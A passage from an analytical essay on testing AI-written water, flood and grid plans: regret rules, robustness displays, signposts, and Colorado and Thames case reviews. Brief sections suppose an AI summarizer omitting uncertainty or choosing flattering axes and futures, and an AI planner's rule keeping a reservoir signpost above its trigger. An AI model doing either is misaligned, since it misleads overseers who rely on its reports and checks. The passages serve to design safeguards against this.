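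| Plan | Worst result | Largest regret | Gain if demand doubles, as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid rebuild | −25 | 30 | 35 |
| Staged rebuild | −5 | 20 | 30 |
| Gradual upgrade | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Present grid | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The staged rebuild gives up $5 billion in the expected future but avoids most of the possible loss. A strict rule against losing any money would still reject it. Evidence suggests that real plans can benefit from this kind of flexibility. *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies* (2017) compared coastal defenses built to a fixed schedule with defenses that respond to observed sea levels and storm surges. The responsive plans dominated the fixed ones and were more robust.

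Maximin can undervalue a first stage meant mainly to gather information. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a paper on interpreting data of unknown quality, explains that a maximin rule leads people to ignore such data because, in the worst case, they are uninformative. By the same logic, maximin would treat a trial district as an expense with no benefit. Minimax regret, by contrast, penalizes ignoring data that could have been valuable.

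Performance goals should cover benefits as well as harms. The region could require a plan to lose no more than $10 billion in any future and to gain at least $30 billion whenever demand doubles or triples. The rapid rebuild misses the first goal, the gradual upgrade and the present grid miss the second, and only the staged rebuild meets both in all four futures.

Finally, reviewers should see the forgone gain beside the score. If they see only that the gradual upgrade succeeds in every future, it sounds like the obvious choice. Adding that it gives up $50 billion if demand triples shows the region what it would be paying for that safety. Reviewers can calculate this figure from runs they already have. However, it counts only gains that some plan on the list would achieve, so the score sheet will show no forgone gain if nobody proposed an ambitious plan.

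With these precautions, the fifth premise holds reasonably well for plans that people can stop or reverse. Otherwise, a test based on worst cases or on avoiding losses may well reject the plans that made an AI system worth consulting.

### Plans that staging cannot rescue

Carrying out a plan in stages works only if the early steps do limited harm and reveal whether the later ones will succeed. A plan to eradicate a crop pest by releasing an organism that spreads on its own has no small first step, because the organism might spread across a continent after a single release.

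Other plans provide no benefit until they are complete. In *Avoiding Investment Regret*, Van Der Weyden and Fad’L note that protecting a coast may require expensive and largely irreversible construction, and propose real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open. This method helps a town that can start with a low wall and raise it later. It is much less useful for a storm barrier across an estuary, which keeps out no water until the last gate is in place. The builders can stop halfway, but they will have spent much of the money and learned little about how the barrier performs in a storm.

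Some failures may also appear only at full scale. A power grid's new control software might work in every trial district but cause a blackout once the whole region depends on it. Engineers could keep the old equipment running as a backup for several years, unless the plan relies on the savings from scrapping it at once.

Regret can be too permissive for plans like these because it counts a $25 billion loss and a missed $25 billion gain as equally bad. A region that misses a gain may get another chance, but one that goes bankrupt or loses electricity for months may not recover. A fixed limit on irreversible harm is sensible, even if it rules out a plan with a high average gain. The same limit should apply to doing nothing, since delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a town puts off moving until the sea has destroyed its houses.

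## Whether decision makers understand the results

The sixth premise of the case for testing AI-written plans is that reviewers correctly read the score sheet of each plan's tradeoffs. The score sheet is useful only if they do, and most reviewers are not analysts. City council members may have one evening to read a summary of thousands of simulations, and if they misread it, they may approve a bad plan even though the test revealed its faults.

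### Four displays and how people can misread them

Suppose the council is comparing three ways to supply the city with water, each tested in the same 1,000 futures.

| Plan | Cost ($ million) | No water shortage (percent of futures) | Village wells stay wet (percent of futures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 100 | 55 | 90 |
| AI-written plan | 400 | 80 | 60 |
| New pipeline | 700 | 85 | 85 |

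A council member can read down a column of this robustness table to rank the plans on one goal, or across a row to see one plan's strengths and weaknesses. The AI-written plan's 80 percent is the share of futures that analysts chose in which it avoided a shortage, and the easiest mistake is to read that figure as the plan's chance of avoiding one.

Readers in the Colorado basin have a particular reason to mistake robustness scores for probabilities, because risk and robustness are both expressed there as percentages of simulations. The Bureau of Reclamation explains that in traditional risk analysis, the risk to Lake Powell is the percentage of simulations in which the lake falls below a critical level. The bureau's robustness scores cover a much broader set of conditions, and it uses them to rank alternatives, not to estimate the likelihood of success.

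A scenario box lists the conditions under which a plan usually fails. Suppose the conditions for the AI-written plan are a drought of more than eight years and farmers who refuse to sell water. The box contains 180 of the 1,000 futures, and the plan fails in 160 of those 180, or 89 percent. A hurried reader might forget the conditions and report that the plan has an 89 percent chance of failing. Another might assume that the plan is safe outside the box, although it fails in 40 of the 820 futures there.

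Council members can use the box to work out their own estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of both conditions occurring together would put the plan's chance of failure at

0.05 × 160/180 + 0.95 × 40/820 ≈ 9 percent

A colleague who thinks the chance is 50 percent would get about 47 percent. Both figures are rough, because the calculation treats all the futures inside the box as equally likely, and likewise all those outside it. But they show how little one can infer about the odds from the table's 80 percent. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Affected Environment and Environmental Consequences* (2026), part of the draft impact statement, encourages readers to judge for themselves how likely harm is. Its bar charts compare the conditions in which each alternative is vulnerable with the historical record.

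A parallel-coordinate plot has one vertical axis for each measure and one line for each plan. If the best values are at the top, the line for the present system starts high on cost, drops to the bottom for shortages and rises again for the wells. Two lines cross between axes when there is a tradeoff, with each plan better on one of the two measures. But readers can see crossings only between neighboring axes. With the axes in the table's order, the lines for the AI-written plan and the pipeline do not cross between shortages and wells, because the pipeline is better on both. They would cross between cost and wells if those axes were next to each other. A reader who looks at only one pair of axes could miss the tradeoff. Analysts also often stretch each axis to run from the worst plan to the best, which can make a difference of two percentage points look as large as one of fifty.

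A tradeoff curve plots two measures against each other, such as cost and the share of futures without a shortage. Moving from the present system to the AI-written plan costs $300 million and raises that share by 25 percentage points. Moving on to the pipeline costs another $300 million and adds only five. Decision makers might stop at the AI-written plan because the curve flattens there, without seeing that those five points might include the futures in which the city runs completely dry. The curve also leaves out the wells, where the AI-written plan does worst.

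Hadjimichael, Schlumberger and Haasnoot (2024) point out in *Data visualisation for decision making under deep uncertainty* that choosing which measures to show is part of framing the problem and can affect the final decision. They add that a scatter plot quickly becomes hard to read when it shows more than three measures.

### What experiments have measured

Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand these displays. Hadjimichael and colleagues knew of no systematic evaluation of how different displays influence decisions when uncertainty is deep and the parties disagree. They also distinguished interpreting a display from using it, since people may know what an error bar means but ignore it when making a decision.

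In a talk reported by Maven's Notebook (*Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios*, 2023), Andrew Parker, a behavioral scientist at RAND, said evidence is lacking partly because few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Phadnis (2017) describes a search that found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students. Two tested its effect on people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

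Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two experiments on the boxes that scenario discovery produces. Analysts can sometimes make a box simpler and more accurate by combining several inputs into one. Participants preferred these boxes mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. For the city, that would favor combining rainfall with snowfall rather than with interest rates. In separate interviews, experts found scenarios written by hand easier to understand and most useful for defining a problem. They thought the computed ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing tradeoffs and making choices. These results concern what people preferred and found useful, which can differ from what they understood.

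In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) measured people's choices instead. Participants recommended a strategy for a hypothetical fishery, balancing income against the health of the fish stock. The researchers randomly gave each participant a computer display based on either several distinct scenarios or forecasts with probabilities. Participants could explore 18 strategies with fairly high expected value, including five designed to do well across a wide range of futures.

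The two groups explored the options similarly and were equally good at finding strategies with high expected value. But the scenario group chose the robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to say they had pictured a single future and planned for it.

This is good evidence that a display can change what people choose. It doesn't show that the scenario group understood the fishery better, since a display that draws attention to bad outcomes could have the same effect on people who understood very little. It also doesn't show what people would do if the robust choice meant giving up a large gain, because all 18 strategies had fairly high expected value.

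The most direct test of understanding is *A pathways analysis dashboard prototype for multi-risk systems*, by Schlumberger, Šakić Trogrlić and colleagues (2025). They built an interactive website that compares sequences of flood and drought measures on a Dutch river, and asked 54 people questions with known answers. Of them, 42 worked in research, and 13 specialized in planning under deep uncertainty or in adaptive plans. The researchers separately asked how easy each display was to use and how confident people felt.

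Each participant saw one of three displays, chosen at random. Participants answered between 71 and 80 percent of the questions correctly, depending on their expertise. They did much worse when asked which option was most robust across several objectives.

| Display | Correctly named the most robust option |
|---|---|
| Parallel-coordinate plot | 0 of 13 |
| Stacked bars, early version with a software error | 1 of 9 |
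| Stacked bars, after the correction | 8 of 10 |
| Heat map (a grid of colored cells) | About 30 percent |

The groups were small. The website also didn't explain how to combine robustness scores for different objectives, which probably accounts for much of the difference, because the stacked bars add up the scores for the reader. Even so, participants said they would use the parallel-coordinate plot again. With the stacked bars, they tended to feel confident in their answers but did not find the display easy to use. A council that only asks its members whether a chart was clear may therefore learn little about whether they read it correctly.

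Because of the software error, some bars had different lengths even though the options performed equally well. A mistake in a chart can evidently mislead people even when the results behind it are sound. Some participants also had trouble with the concept of robustness, and one wrote, "I struggle to understand how to evaluate robustness." Participants wanted to know why one option did better than another, which the website did little to explain.

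The sixth premise therefore has weak support when council members read the results alone. If specialists and other researchers often fail to identify the most robust option from a chart, an elected official with no training is unlikely to do better. But Schlumberger and colleagues deliberately tested their website without an introduction, whereas an agency can train its reviewers and answer their questions.

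### Training and a public tool on the Colorado

The Bureau of Reclamation made an unusually large effort to do this. In 2023 it held six training webinars on the river model, streamflow, reservoir operations and decision making under deep uncertainty, for an audience that included tribes, irrigation districts, environmental groups and Mexico. Late that year it also opened a public web tool. Users could choose from hundreds of operating strategies or design their own, and the tool ran each new strategy through thousands of futures with the bureau's simulator. Users then set the performance goals they cared about, and the tool calculated how robust each strategy was and when it would fail.

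By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. Even if each strategy came from a different user, 435 of the registered users, or 55 percent, created none. They may have learned something by exploring the existing strategies, but some may have visited only once. The count of strategies doesn't show whether their designers interpreted the scores correctly. The bureau writes only that "it is assumed" that many users gained valuable knowledge.

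There is better evidence that a smaller group understood the results. The tool strongly influenced the releases and cuts in Maximum Operational Flexibility, and staff of the bureau, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service also used it to define goals for Enhanced Coordination. Those two alternatives protected Lake Powell best in the draft analysis. The people who used the tool must have understood its results well enough to turn them into operating rules, but most were specialists with months to work on the problem.

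Castle and colleagues, who are outside experts, also praised the draft's effort to show the public how different policies might perform in an uncertain future. Their approval is encouraging, but they have long experience with the river, so it is little evidence of what a farmer or a city official understood from the same pages. A short quiz after each webinar, with questions such as whether a score of 24 percent is a probability, would have provided more direct evidence.

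People can also understand a result without acting on it. Clayton (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, argues that modeled climate futures often fail to guide action partly because people cannot easily imagine themselves in them. Clayton proposes that a future influences decisions more when people can picture it and turn it into a story, and when others around them take it seriously. The framework is based on earlier psychological research, not a new experiment.

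If Clayton is right, the council might respond more to an account of the eighth summer of a drought, with farmers refusing to sell and the reservoirs nearly empty, than to a box with two thresholds. But Parker warns that a future may seem more likely simply because it is easy to imagine, and that adding details can strengthen the effect. People may find a hot future with sprawling cities more believable than a hot future alone, although the combination can't be more likely than either part. The council's story should therefore come with the number of futures it represents and a reminder that this number is not a probability.

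### When an AI system writes the summary

Reviewers of an AI-written plan will probably also want AI help understanding the results. Hadjimichael and colleagues see automatically written text as one opportunity to make such analyses easier to use. A language model can answer a council member's questions in plain words at any hour.

It is less clear that such help improves judgment. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment in which 348 people compared startup companies and predicted which would do better. Some worked under time pressure and some used a language model. Both conditions changed how people thought about the problem, but neither significantly changed the accuracy of their predictions. People who used the language model experienced more information overload and felt less ownership of their thinking. Judging startups differs from reading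 robustness results, and a summary written for the council might work better than a general chatbot. But the finding is a reason not to assume that an AI assistant will improve the council's decision.

Whoever writes a summary also chooses what to leave out. Jody Wong, a RAND researcher who spoke alongside Parker, gave the example of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An investigation later found that officials had removed expressions of uncertainty from the intelligence or had not made them clear enough in the public version. An AI system could do the same without intent to mislead, because shorter, more confident text is easier to read.

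Suppose the summary of the water plan says that the plan avoids shortages in 80 percent of futures and that the shortages in the rest are "usually brief". Of the 200 failures, 150 might last less than a month and 12 more than a year. The summary would be accurate, but the council would not learn about the 12 futures that matter most. The AI system could also choose axes that make the plan look good, or illustrate the plan with three futures in which it does well. If the same system wrote the plan, its blind spots could affect both the plan and the account of the plan's faults.

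Reviewers can check such a summary because every run is a row in a table, with the assumptions and results side by side. They could begin with a few queries:

- count the rows, to confirm that nobody has dropped any futures
- recalculate the 80 percent from the individual results
- sort the failures by length and read the ten worst
- change the definition of a shortage slightly and see whether the plans keep their order

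Few council members can write these queries, so an engineer or a separate AI system would have to translate their questions into queries. Someone should also rerun a few randomly chosen futures from their assumptions, in case the table is wrong. The testers can publish a digital fingerprint of the table before the summarizing system receives it, so that anyone can detect later changes.

The Colorado review included some checks of this kind. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Batch Peer Review for CRSS Modeling of Post-2026 Alternatives* reports that the bureau gave a reviewer corrected data for one model run and verified that the draft statement used the right version of the results throughout. The US Geological Survey's *Modeled dissolved oxygen and water temperature in the Colorado River* (2026) provides simulated water temperatures and oxygen levels below Glen Canyon Dam for eight alternatives.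 Readers can check claims about river temperatures against those data.

Spot checks are quite effective against false statements. If a summary makes 60 factual claims and six are wrong, checking 20 at random has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one error. But spot checks will not reveal what the summary omits. To guard against omissions, the city can decide before anyone sees the results what the summary must contain, including the worst ten futures, the conditions under which the plan fails, the forgone gains and the assumptions that never varied. It can also ask a second AI system, which had no part in the plan, to write the strongest case against it from the same table. Both documents should be short to reduce the risk of information overload.

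The council can test its understanding before it votes. An analyst could describe ten futures that the summary doesn't mention and ask each member to pick the five in which the plan fails. A member who picks five at random has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least four right. If most members do badly, the city should rewrite the summary and explain it again, which would cost far less than a mistaken vote on a 30-year plan. If they do well, they have learned when the plan fails in the simulator, though they may still not know why.

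## Signposts and adaptive plans: noticing failure during execution

A council can interpret every test result correctly and still approve a plan with a fault that no test revealed. The seventh premise of the case for testing AI-written plans is that people can notice in time when such a plan is failing. They have to know what to watch, and the warning has to come early enough for them to finish responding.

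### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

Assumption-based planning, which RAND devised for the US Army, is a method for working out what to watch. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) divide it into five steps.

Planners start by listing the plan's assumptions and identifying the load-bearing ones, meaning those whose failure would change the plan. The Army assumed it would fight alongside allies, but that assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would have operated the same way alone. The plan did depend on the Army's long-range weapons working. Unstated assumptions can be the most dangerous. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of Army doctrine, eight of them unstated, and in the sample they published, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. They suggest asking what each choice in a plan implies about the world.

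Next, planners judge which of these assumptions could fail during the plan's lifetime. They need to consider possible events without predicting which will occur, and people outside the organization may be better at this.

The last three steps prepare for failure. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails, and a hedging action prepares the organization in case it does. Clearing space indoors before a picnic is a hedging action, because it prepares for rain without affecting whether it rains.

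Dewar and colleagues illustrate the steps with an account by Peter Schwartz, a former planner at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, assuming gas prices would stay as high as they had been for nearly ten years. Prices depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35 percent of their gas from the Soviet Union. If relations improved, those countries might drop the limit and let in more cheap Soviet gas.

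Shell's planners therefore watched for a thaw. They named people who might lead one, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Shell hedged by working to make the platform cheaper and by not paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. It also took a shaping action by researching a cleaner gasoline that it could sell for more even if oil became cheap.

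A participant told this success story afterwards, and it leaves out how many other signposts Shell watched without benefit. Dewar and colleagues concede that short-term results cannot prove a planning method works, and they judge it instead by whether planners find it useful.

### Leaving time to act

Marjolijn Haasnoot and others introduced a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in 2013. It assumes that as conditions change, every measure eventually reaches a "tipping point", where it no longer meets its goal. Planners draw a diagram like a subway map, with a line for each measure and places where they can switch lines.

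*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes a Dutch plan to protect the supply of fresh water from salt water, which moves up the rivers as the sea rises. The Dutch planned to enlarge a supply channel near Gouda to carry 15 cubic meters a second. Later they could enlarge it to 24, add another inlet upstream, or accept saltier water and change land use.

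A switch works only if

time from signal to tipping point > time to decide + time to build

Suppose the coastal town's two-meter wall is high enough until the sea has risen 50 centimeters, and the town needs four years to approve another meter and six to build it. If the sea rises one centimeter a year, the town has to start when the rise reaches 40 centimeters. If the sea rises two centimeters a year, starting at 40 leaves only five years, so the town has to start at 30. To be safe, the town should therefore set its trigger to allow for the fastest plausible rise.

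If a warning is likely but will come too late, Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider acting now. If no warning will come, planners can wait only if a response that begins after the assumption fails would still help in time. Haasnoot and colleagues agree that waiting for a signal may be too risky for flood defenses that take a long time to build.

### The Thames Barrier

England's Environment Agency published an adaptive plan for London's flood defenses, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012. The defenses include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that opened in 1983. Brand and Haigh, who worked on projections of gate closures, say closures should average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. Climate London's *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) lists this limit as one of the plan's thresholds. Another is a 1-in-1,000-year water level above 6.5 meters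 at the barrier. Engineers have to finish the next improvements before conditions reach the thresholds.

The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and reviews the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. By 2021 it had found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated and the defenses were deteriorating faster. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, also from the agency, lists the changes the agency made after its first full review.

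| Part of the plan | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for upgrading defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for choosing how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

Both sides of the timing condition changed. Upstream, the agency expects to need the work sooner. Downstream, the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor is still 2040, but planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, and that doesn't include time for construction. The agency wants the successor working by 2070, 30 years after the deadline.

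That date may be too late. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Financial Times quoted unnamed officials as expecting to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060. If the work takes 30 years from the decision, the agency should decide between 2020 and 2030. It plans to reassess the options by 2030.

The number of closures gave little warning of this. Operators closed the barrier 75 times in the 2000s and 74 times in the 2010s, according to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*. RIA Novosti counts 50 closures in 2013–14 alone, which leaves about 24 for the rest of the decade. The total had passed 220 by August 2026, which suggests about five closures a year since 2020. Officials expect 50 a year by 2035, but the count so far shows no such trend. The case for acting earlier therefore rests on projections, and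 anyone who waited for closures to rise steadily would probably act too late.

The barrier's operators can also change the count, because they sometimes close the gates to keep the tide out when the river is already high. Ivan Haigh, quoted in the same article, said that continuing these closures would end the barrier's useful life by 2030 or 2035. He was fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if operators stopped them, forecasts improved and London raised its walls. The resulting drop in closures would not mean that the sea was rising more slowly.

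### Slow trends in noisy records

The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which covers flood protection and fresh water, has a Signal Group of ten experts who watch for reasons to carry out or change its plan. In 2017 the group gave early warning that sea-level rise might accelerate and that heavy rain was increasing. By 2018 the sea-level warning had led to more research but had not changed the schedule of works.

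Haasnoot and colleagues report when signs of climate change should become detectable in the Netherlands. They simulated many possible records for a climate 4°C warmer by 2100 and applied a statistical test that would give a false alarm 5 percent of the time if nothing had changed. In half the records, the test detected worsening summer drought, measured by the shortage of rain, between about 2025 and 2035. It did not detect a fall in average summer river flow until about 2035 to 2045. It detected sea level rise by 2035 on average. If the Dutch waited for the river signal before starting reservoirs that took ten years to build, the reservoirs might not be ready until 2055.

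The delay arises because a slow trend is small compared with the difference between one year and the next. Suppose the city's river loses b percent of its original flow each year, while ordinary variation has a standard deviation of σ percent. If each year's variation is independent of the last, a similar test has an even chance of detecting the decline after about

n ≈ (5.7 · σ / b)^(2/3) years

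If the river's flow declines by 0.5 percent a year with variation of 20 percent, recognizing the trend takes 37 years. The city's plan lasts only 30 years, and the river would have lost almost a fifth of its flow by year 37. Real rivers often have runs of dry years, which make a trend even harder to recognize.

The city can detect the decline sooner if it accepts more false alarms or finds a steadier signpost. The table shows the chance of detecting the same decline after 20 years.

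| Ordinary variation in the signpost | 5 percent false alarms | 25 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 16 percent | 49 percent |
| 5 percent | 83 percent | 97 percent |

Haasnoot and colleagues suggest using signals of different strengths for different purposes. They would call a signal strong if the probability of it occurring by chance were less than 5 percent, and weak if that probability were nearer 25 percent. A weak signal can be enough to begin research or preparation, while a large investment usually needs a strong one. But they would consider acting on a weak signal if the project took 20 to 30 years and projections agreed with the signal.

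Flood damage is a convincing signpost because people care about it directly, but severe floods are too rare to reveal a trend quickly. Average river flow is less dramatic but usually gives an earlier signal. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend combining several signposts and accounting for the tendency of related ones to move together.

Adding signposts also adds false alarms. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes four criteria for judging signposts: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The last two conflict because a more complete set needs more signposts. If the city watches 20 unrelated signposts, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. After several false alarms, officials may start ignoring the alarms.

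### Signposts for an AI-written plan

The city can require the AI system to submit its load-bearing assumptions with the water plan. For each assumption, the system should name a signpost, a threshold, a data source, a response, and how long the response would take. Reviewers can then check whether each response would come in time, even if they can't follow the operating rule.

Suppose the plan calls for building a pipeline if farmers refuse to sell water, and the reservoirs would last five years after the first refusals. The pipeline takes three years to approve and four to build, so the city would run out of water two years before the pipeline opened. But if the city obtains the land and permits now, as a hedging action, it can wait for the first refusals before starting the four years of construction and still finish in time.

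The AI system's list may miss some of its assumptions, such as that farmers will always sell. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that planners can never know they have found every assumption, but expect the list to improve each time people repeat the exercise. Separate critics should therefore make their own list before they read the AI system's.

The city can also compare events with the simulations every year to catch problems that nobody listed in advance. If the water table in the third year is lower than in any of the 1,000 simulated futures for that year, something is wrong with the simulator or the ensemble, and engineers can start looking for the cause. But conditions could stay within the simulated range for 20 years and leave it only in the first severe drought, when the city has little time to respond.

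The planner may also influence the signpost, as the barrier's operators can. Suppose the city will review the plan if its main reservoir falls below 40 percent full. The operating rule might keep the reservoir at 45 percent by pumping heavily from the aquifer, so the city's total reserves could shrink without triggering a review. This could happen even if the AI system did not intend it. Dewar and colleagues prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent, and note that another organization is sometimes better placed to monitor them. The city could track total storage instead of the level of one reservoir, and have a separate agency measure the wells.

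People also have to act on the warning. If the response is expensive, a council may prefer to move the threshold that triggers it. The city could make the response automatic unless the council votes publicly against it, or give the plan an expiry date. The Colorado River guidelines approved in August 2026, for example, cover only 2027 and 2028.

The seventh premise is therefore sound where a steady signpost gives years of warning and the response is quick, as with farm contracts and water prices. It is weak for sudden failures, such as an earthquake that breaks the main aqueduct, because the city can use only the hedges it already has. It is also weak where damage becomes irreversible before anyone can see it. For example, heavy pumping might draw pollution from an old factory site toward the city's wells, and the first contaminated sample might come 15 years later, when stopping the pumps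 would not clean the aquifer. Test wells between the factory and the city could give earlier warning, but only if someone thought of the factory before the pumping began.

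## Whether past decisions can be judged afterwards

A city council might reasonably ask how earlier plans tested for robustness turned out before it relies on such tests for a 30-year plan. The record is short, and even a long one would be hard to interpret, because each plan's results can be observed in only one future.

Suppose a town can build a sturdy flood wall with a 2 percent chance of failing within 30 years, or a cheap one with a 20 percent chance. The cheap wall will hold four times out of five, and people looking back will then think the town was wise to save the money. But a single success is only about 1.2 times as likely with the sturdy wall (98 percent against 80), so it is very weak evidence about the choice. A failure is ten times as likely with the cheap wall, but it can also mislead. The decision may still have been sound if the council knowingly accepted that its wall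 would not stop a surge above four meters and a five-meter surge then arrived.

People can learn more from four narrower questions:

- Did what happened lie inside the ensemble?
- Did the plan fail under the conditions that the analysts had identified?
- Did the analysis change the decision?
- Did the results beat those of similar decisions made without it?

An analysis can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a very wide ensemble will contain almost any outcome but be of little use, and an accurate warning may have no effect.

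### The Colorado warning of 2012

The Colorado River is the best case for checking an old warning, because the 2012 study of the basin published its failure conditions. According to an abstract reprinted in Coyote Gulch's *Rand, Justice, Infrastructure, and Environment* (2013), the study began in January 2010, and RAND joined two years later. RAND then published a companion report by Groves and colleagues.

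The Bureau of Reclamation's *Technical Report G* (2012) describes the test. Analysts combined four ways of projecting the river's flow, six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules for the years after 2026. They simulated the basin to 2060 without any new conservation or supply projects, then looked for conditions that separated the failures from the successes. The table shows two of the results, with flows in millions of acre-feet a year.

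| Failure | Average flow, 2012–2060 | Driest eight years | Simulations with this failure by 2026 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet | Below 15 | Below 13 | 13 |
| The Upper Basin delivers less than 75 million acre-feet in ten years | Below 13.8 | Below 11.2 | 2 |

The flows are "natural" flows, meaning what the river would carry if nobody stored or used its water. The two conditions for a delivery failure had a coverage of 85 percent and a density of 87 percent. A RAND article, reposted by Water Politics as *U.S. Southwest*, warned more plainly that deliveries were at risk if flows fell further and severe dryness lasted eight years or more.

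The dry spell that threatens Lake Mead has already happened. Flow averaged 10.8 million acre-feet from 2020 to 2025, and 2026 has been drier than 2025, when flow was 8.5 million. Even if 2019 had matched the wettest years since 1906, when flow was about 25 million, the average for the eight years from 2019 to 2026 would be at most 12.3 million.

The river is on track to meet that condition too, though the average to 2060 can't be known yet. Flow since 2012 has averaged less than 13 million acre-feet a year. The river would have to carry about 16 million or more a year from 2027 onward to raise the average for the whole period to 15 million. Kartha's *Current and Forecasted Colorado River Conditions* gives an average of 14.6 million over 119 years and 12.4 million over the last 25.

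### Was the warning right?

The actual outcome was within the range of the simulations. Lake Mead fell below 1,050 feet by 2026 in 31 percent of them, and the real lake has also fallen below that level. Some simulations were much worse. In a tenth of those based on climate models, Lake Powell dropped to about 3,400 feet or lower before 2030, while in May 2026 the bureau forecast about 3,511 feet for that September.

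This was partly because the analysts had looked beyond the measured record. Through 2026, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet much less often in simulations that replayed past flows, from river gauges or tree rings, than in the other two kinds. A study based only on replayed history would have shown a lower risk.

The failures themselves have not happened. *Colorado River Basin Storage Continues Slide Toward System Crash* (Castle, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast of 1,037 feet for Lake Mead at the end of September 2026. The Colorado Department of Natural Resources put the flow past the boundary between the basins at slightly more than 84 million acre-feet for the ten years through 2025. The study projected that each failure would probably happen before 2060 if the conditions held, not that either would happen by 2026.

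The warning is also harder to judge because people responded to the drought, and a warning that people heed can look wrong afterwards. The Lower Basin states used 5.85 million acre-feet in 2024, which was 1.65 million less than their full share. By Castle and colleagues' figures, Lake Mead was likely to end September with less than 3 million acre-feet of water above the 1,000-foot level. Without two years of savings on that scale, it might already have fallen below 1,000 feet. The simulations already included some of those cuts, because the 2007 rules required them, but the rest came from later agreements.

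They heeded this one only in part. Know Your Water News' *Reclamation declares Tier 1 shortage for 2026* reports that voluntary conservation in the Lower Basin began by 2014 and mandatory cuts in 2020. The 2012 study had tested a much larger package of conservation, desalination, water reuse and other projects that would provide about 4 million acre-feet a year by 2060 and cost about $5 billion a year. In that test, the package reduced the share of years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet from 22 percent to 2 percent. Nobody has built new supplies on anything like that scale.

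As a result, the reservoirs have little water left for another drought. Castle and colleagues calculate that if 2027 is as dry as 2025, water use will exceed the river's supply by 2.6 million acre-feet, even if each basin cuts its use to the lowest level of recent years. That would reduce the water the government can readily use in the three main reservoirs from 6.2 million acre-feet to 3.6 million. After a year as wet as 2023, the lakes would return to their current levels in less than two years.

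Conventional forecasts have not been a better guide. Castle and colleagues point out that the bureau's low forecast for 2027, meant to represent an unusually dry year, would be wetter than the median year of the past decade. The forecasters use 1991 to 2020 as their reference period, which leaves out much of the recent drying. Analysts in the 2012 study avoided that mistake by looking for flows that would cause trouble instead of predicting which flows were likely.

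### Rules that were not robust enough

In July 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation concluded that the 2007 operating rules "are not robust enough" to protect the people and resources that depend on the river. It noted that the lakes had stayed low despite almost continuous emergency measures and that Glen Canyon Dam faced new risks.

A month later, Lake Mead fell to a record low, and Lake Powell soon followed on August 15, according to the Associated Press' *Lake Powell follows Mead to a new record low* (2026). The Interior Department (2026) said that the two lakes together had not held so little water since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963. The Bureau of Reclamation's *July 2026 Most Probable 24-Month Study* (2026) projected that Lake Powell's inflow for the year would be 36 percent of average.

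One weakness in the rules was visible in 2012. The required cuts grew as Lake Mead fell, but only until it reached 1,025 feet. Below that level, the rules called for the states to consult one another, so the simulations assumed no larger cuts. When the analysts ran these rules through their ensemble, the lake often kept falling.

At least one senior official changed her mind as the river declined. Carly Jerla, who now leads the bureau's long-term planning, once told the environmental magazine Ensia she was confident in the basin's "robust set of policies". She later said, in an article reposted by Coyote Gulch (2025), a blog about Colorado water, "The policies weren't robust enough, and we were in this Band-Aid mode."

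Robust decision making played no part in writing the 2007 rules, so their failure does not count against the method. It is some evidence in the method's favor, since the 2012 test showed that the rules were inadequate 14 years before the government formally reached the same conclusion. But critics of the rules could have reached that conclusion without an ensemble, by noticing that users were taking more water than the river supplied.

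### Louisiana's coastal plan

Louisiana has lost about 2,000 square miles of coastal land since the 1930s. Its master plan is a 50-year program costing about $50 billion. RAND built the tool that helped the state choose projects for the 2012 version, so the plan is a good case for asking whether analysis changes decisions.

The state began with several hundred candidate projects, such as levees, dredged marshes and sediment diversions, which let muddy river water through a levee to build land. Simulators estimated how much land and flood protection each project would provide. Analysts then used the planning tool to look for the combination that achieved the most within limits on money and sediment. They did this under a moderate scenario and a less optimistic one, in which the sea rises and the land sinks faster. Officials compared the results, weighed other aims such as support for fishing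 communities, and settled on 109 projects.

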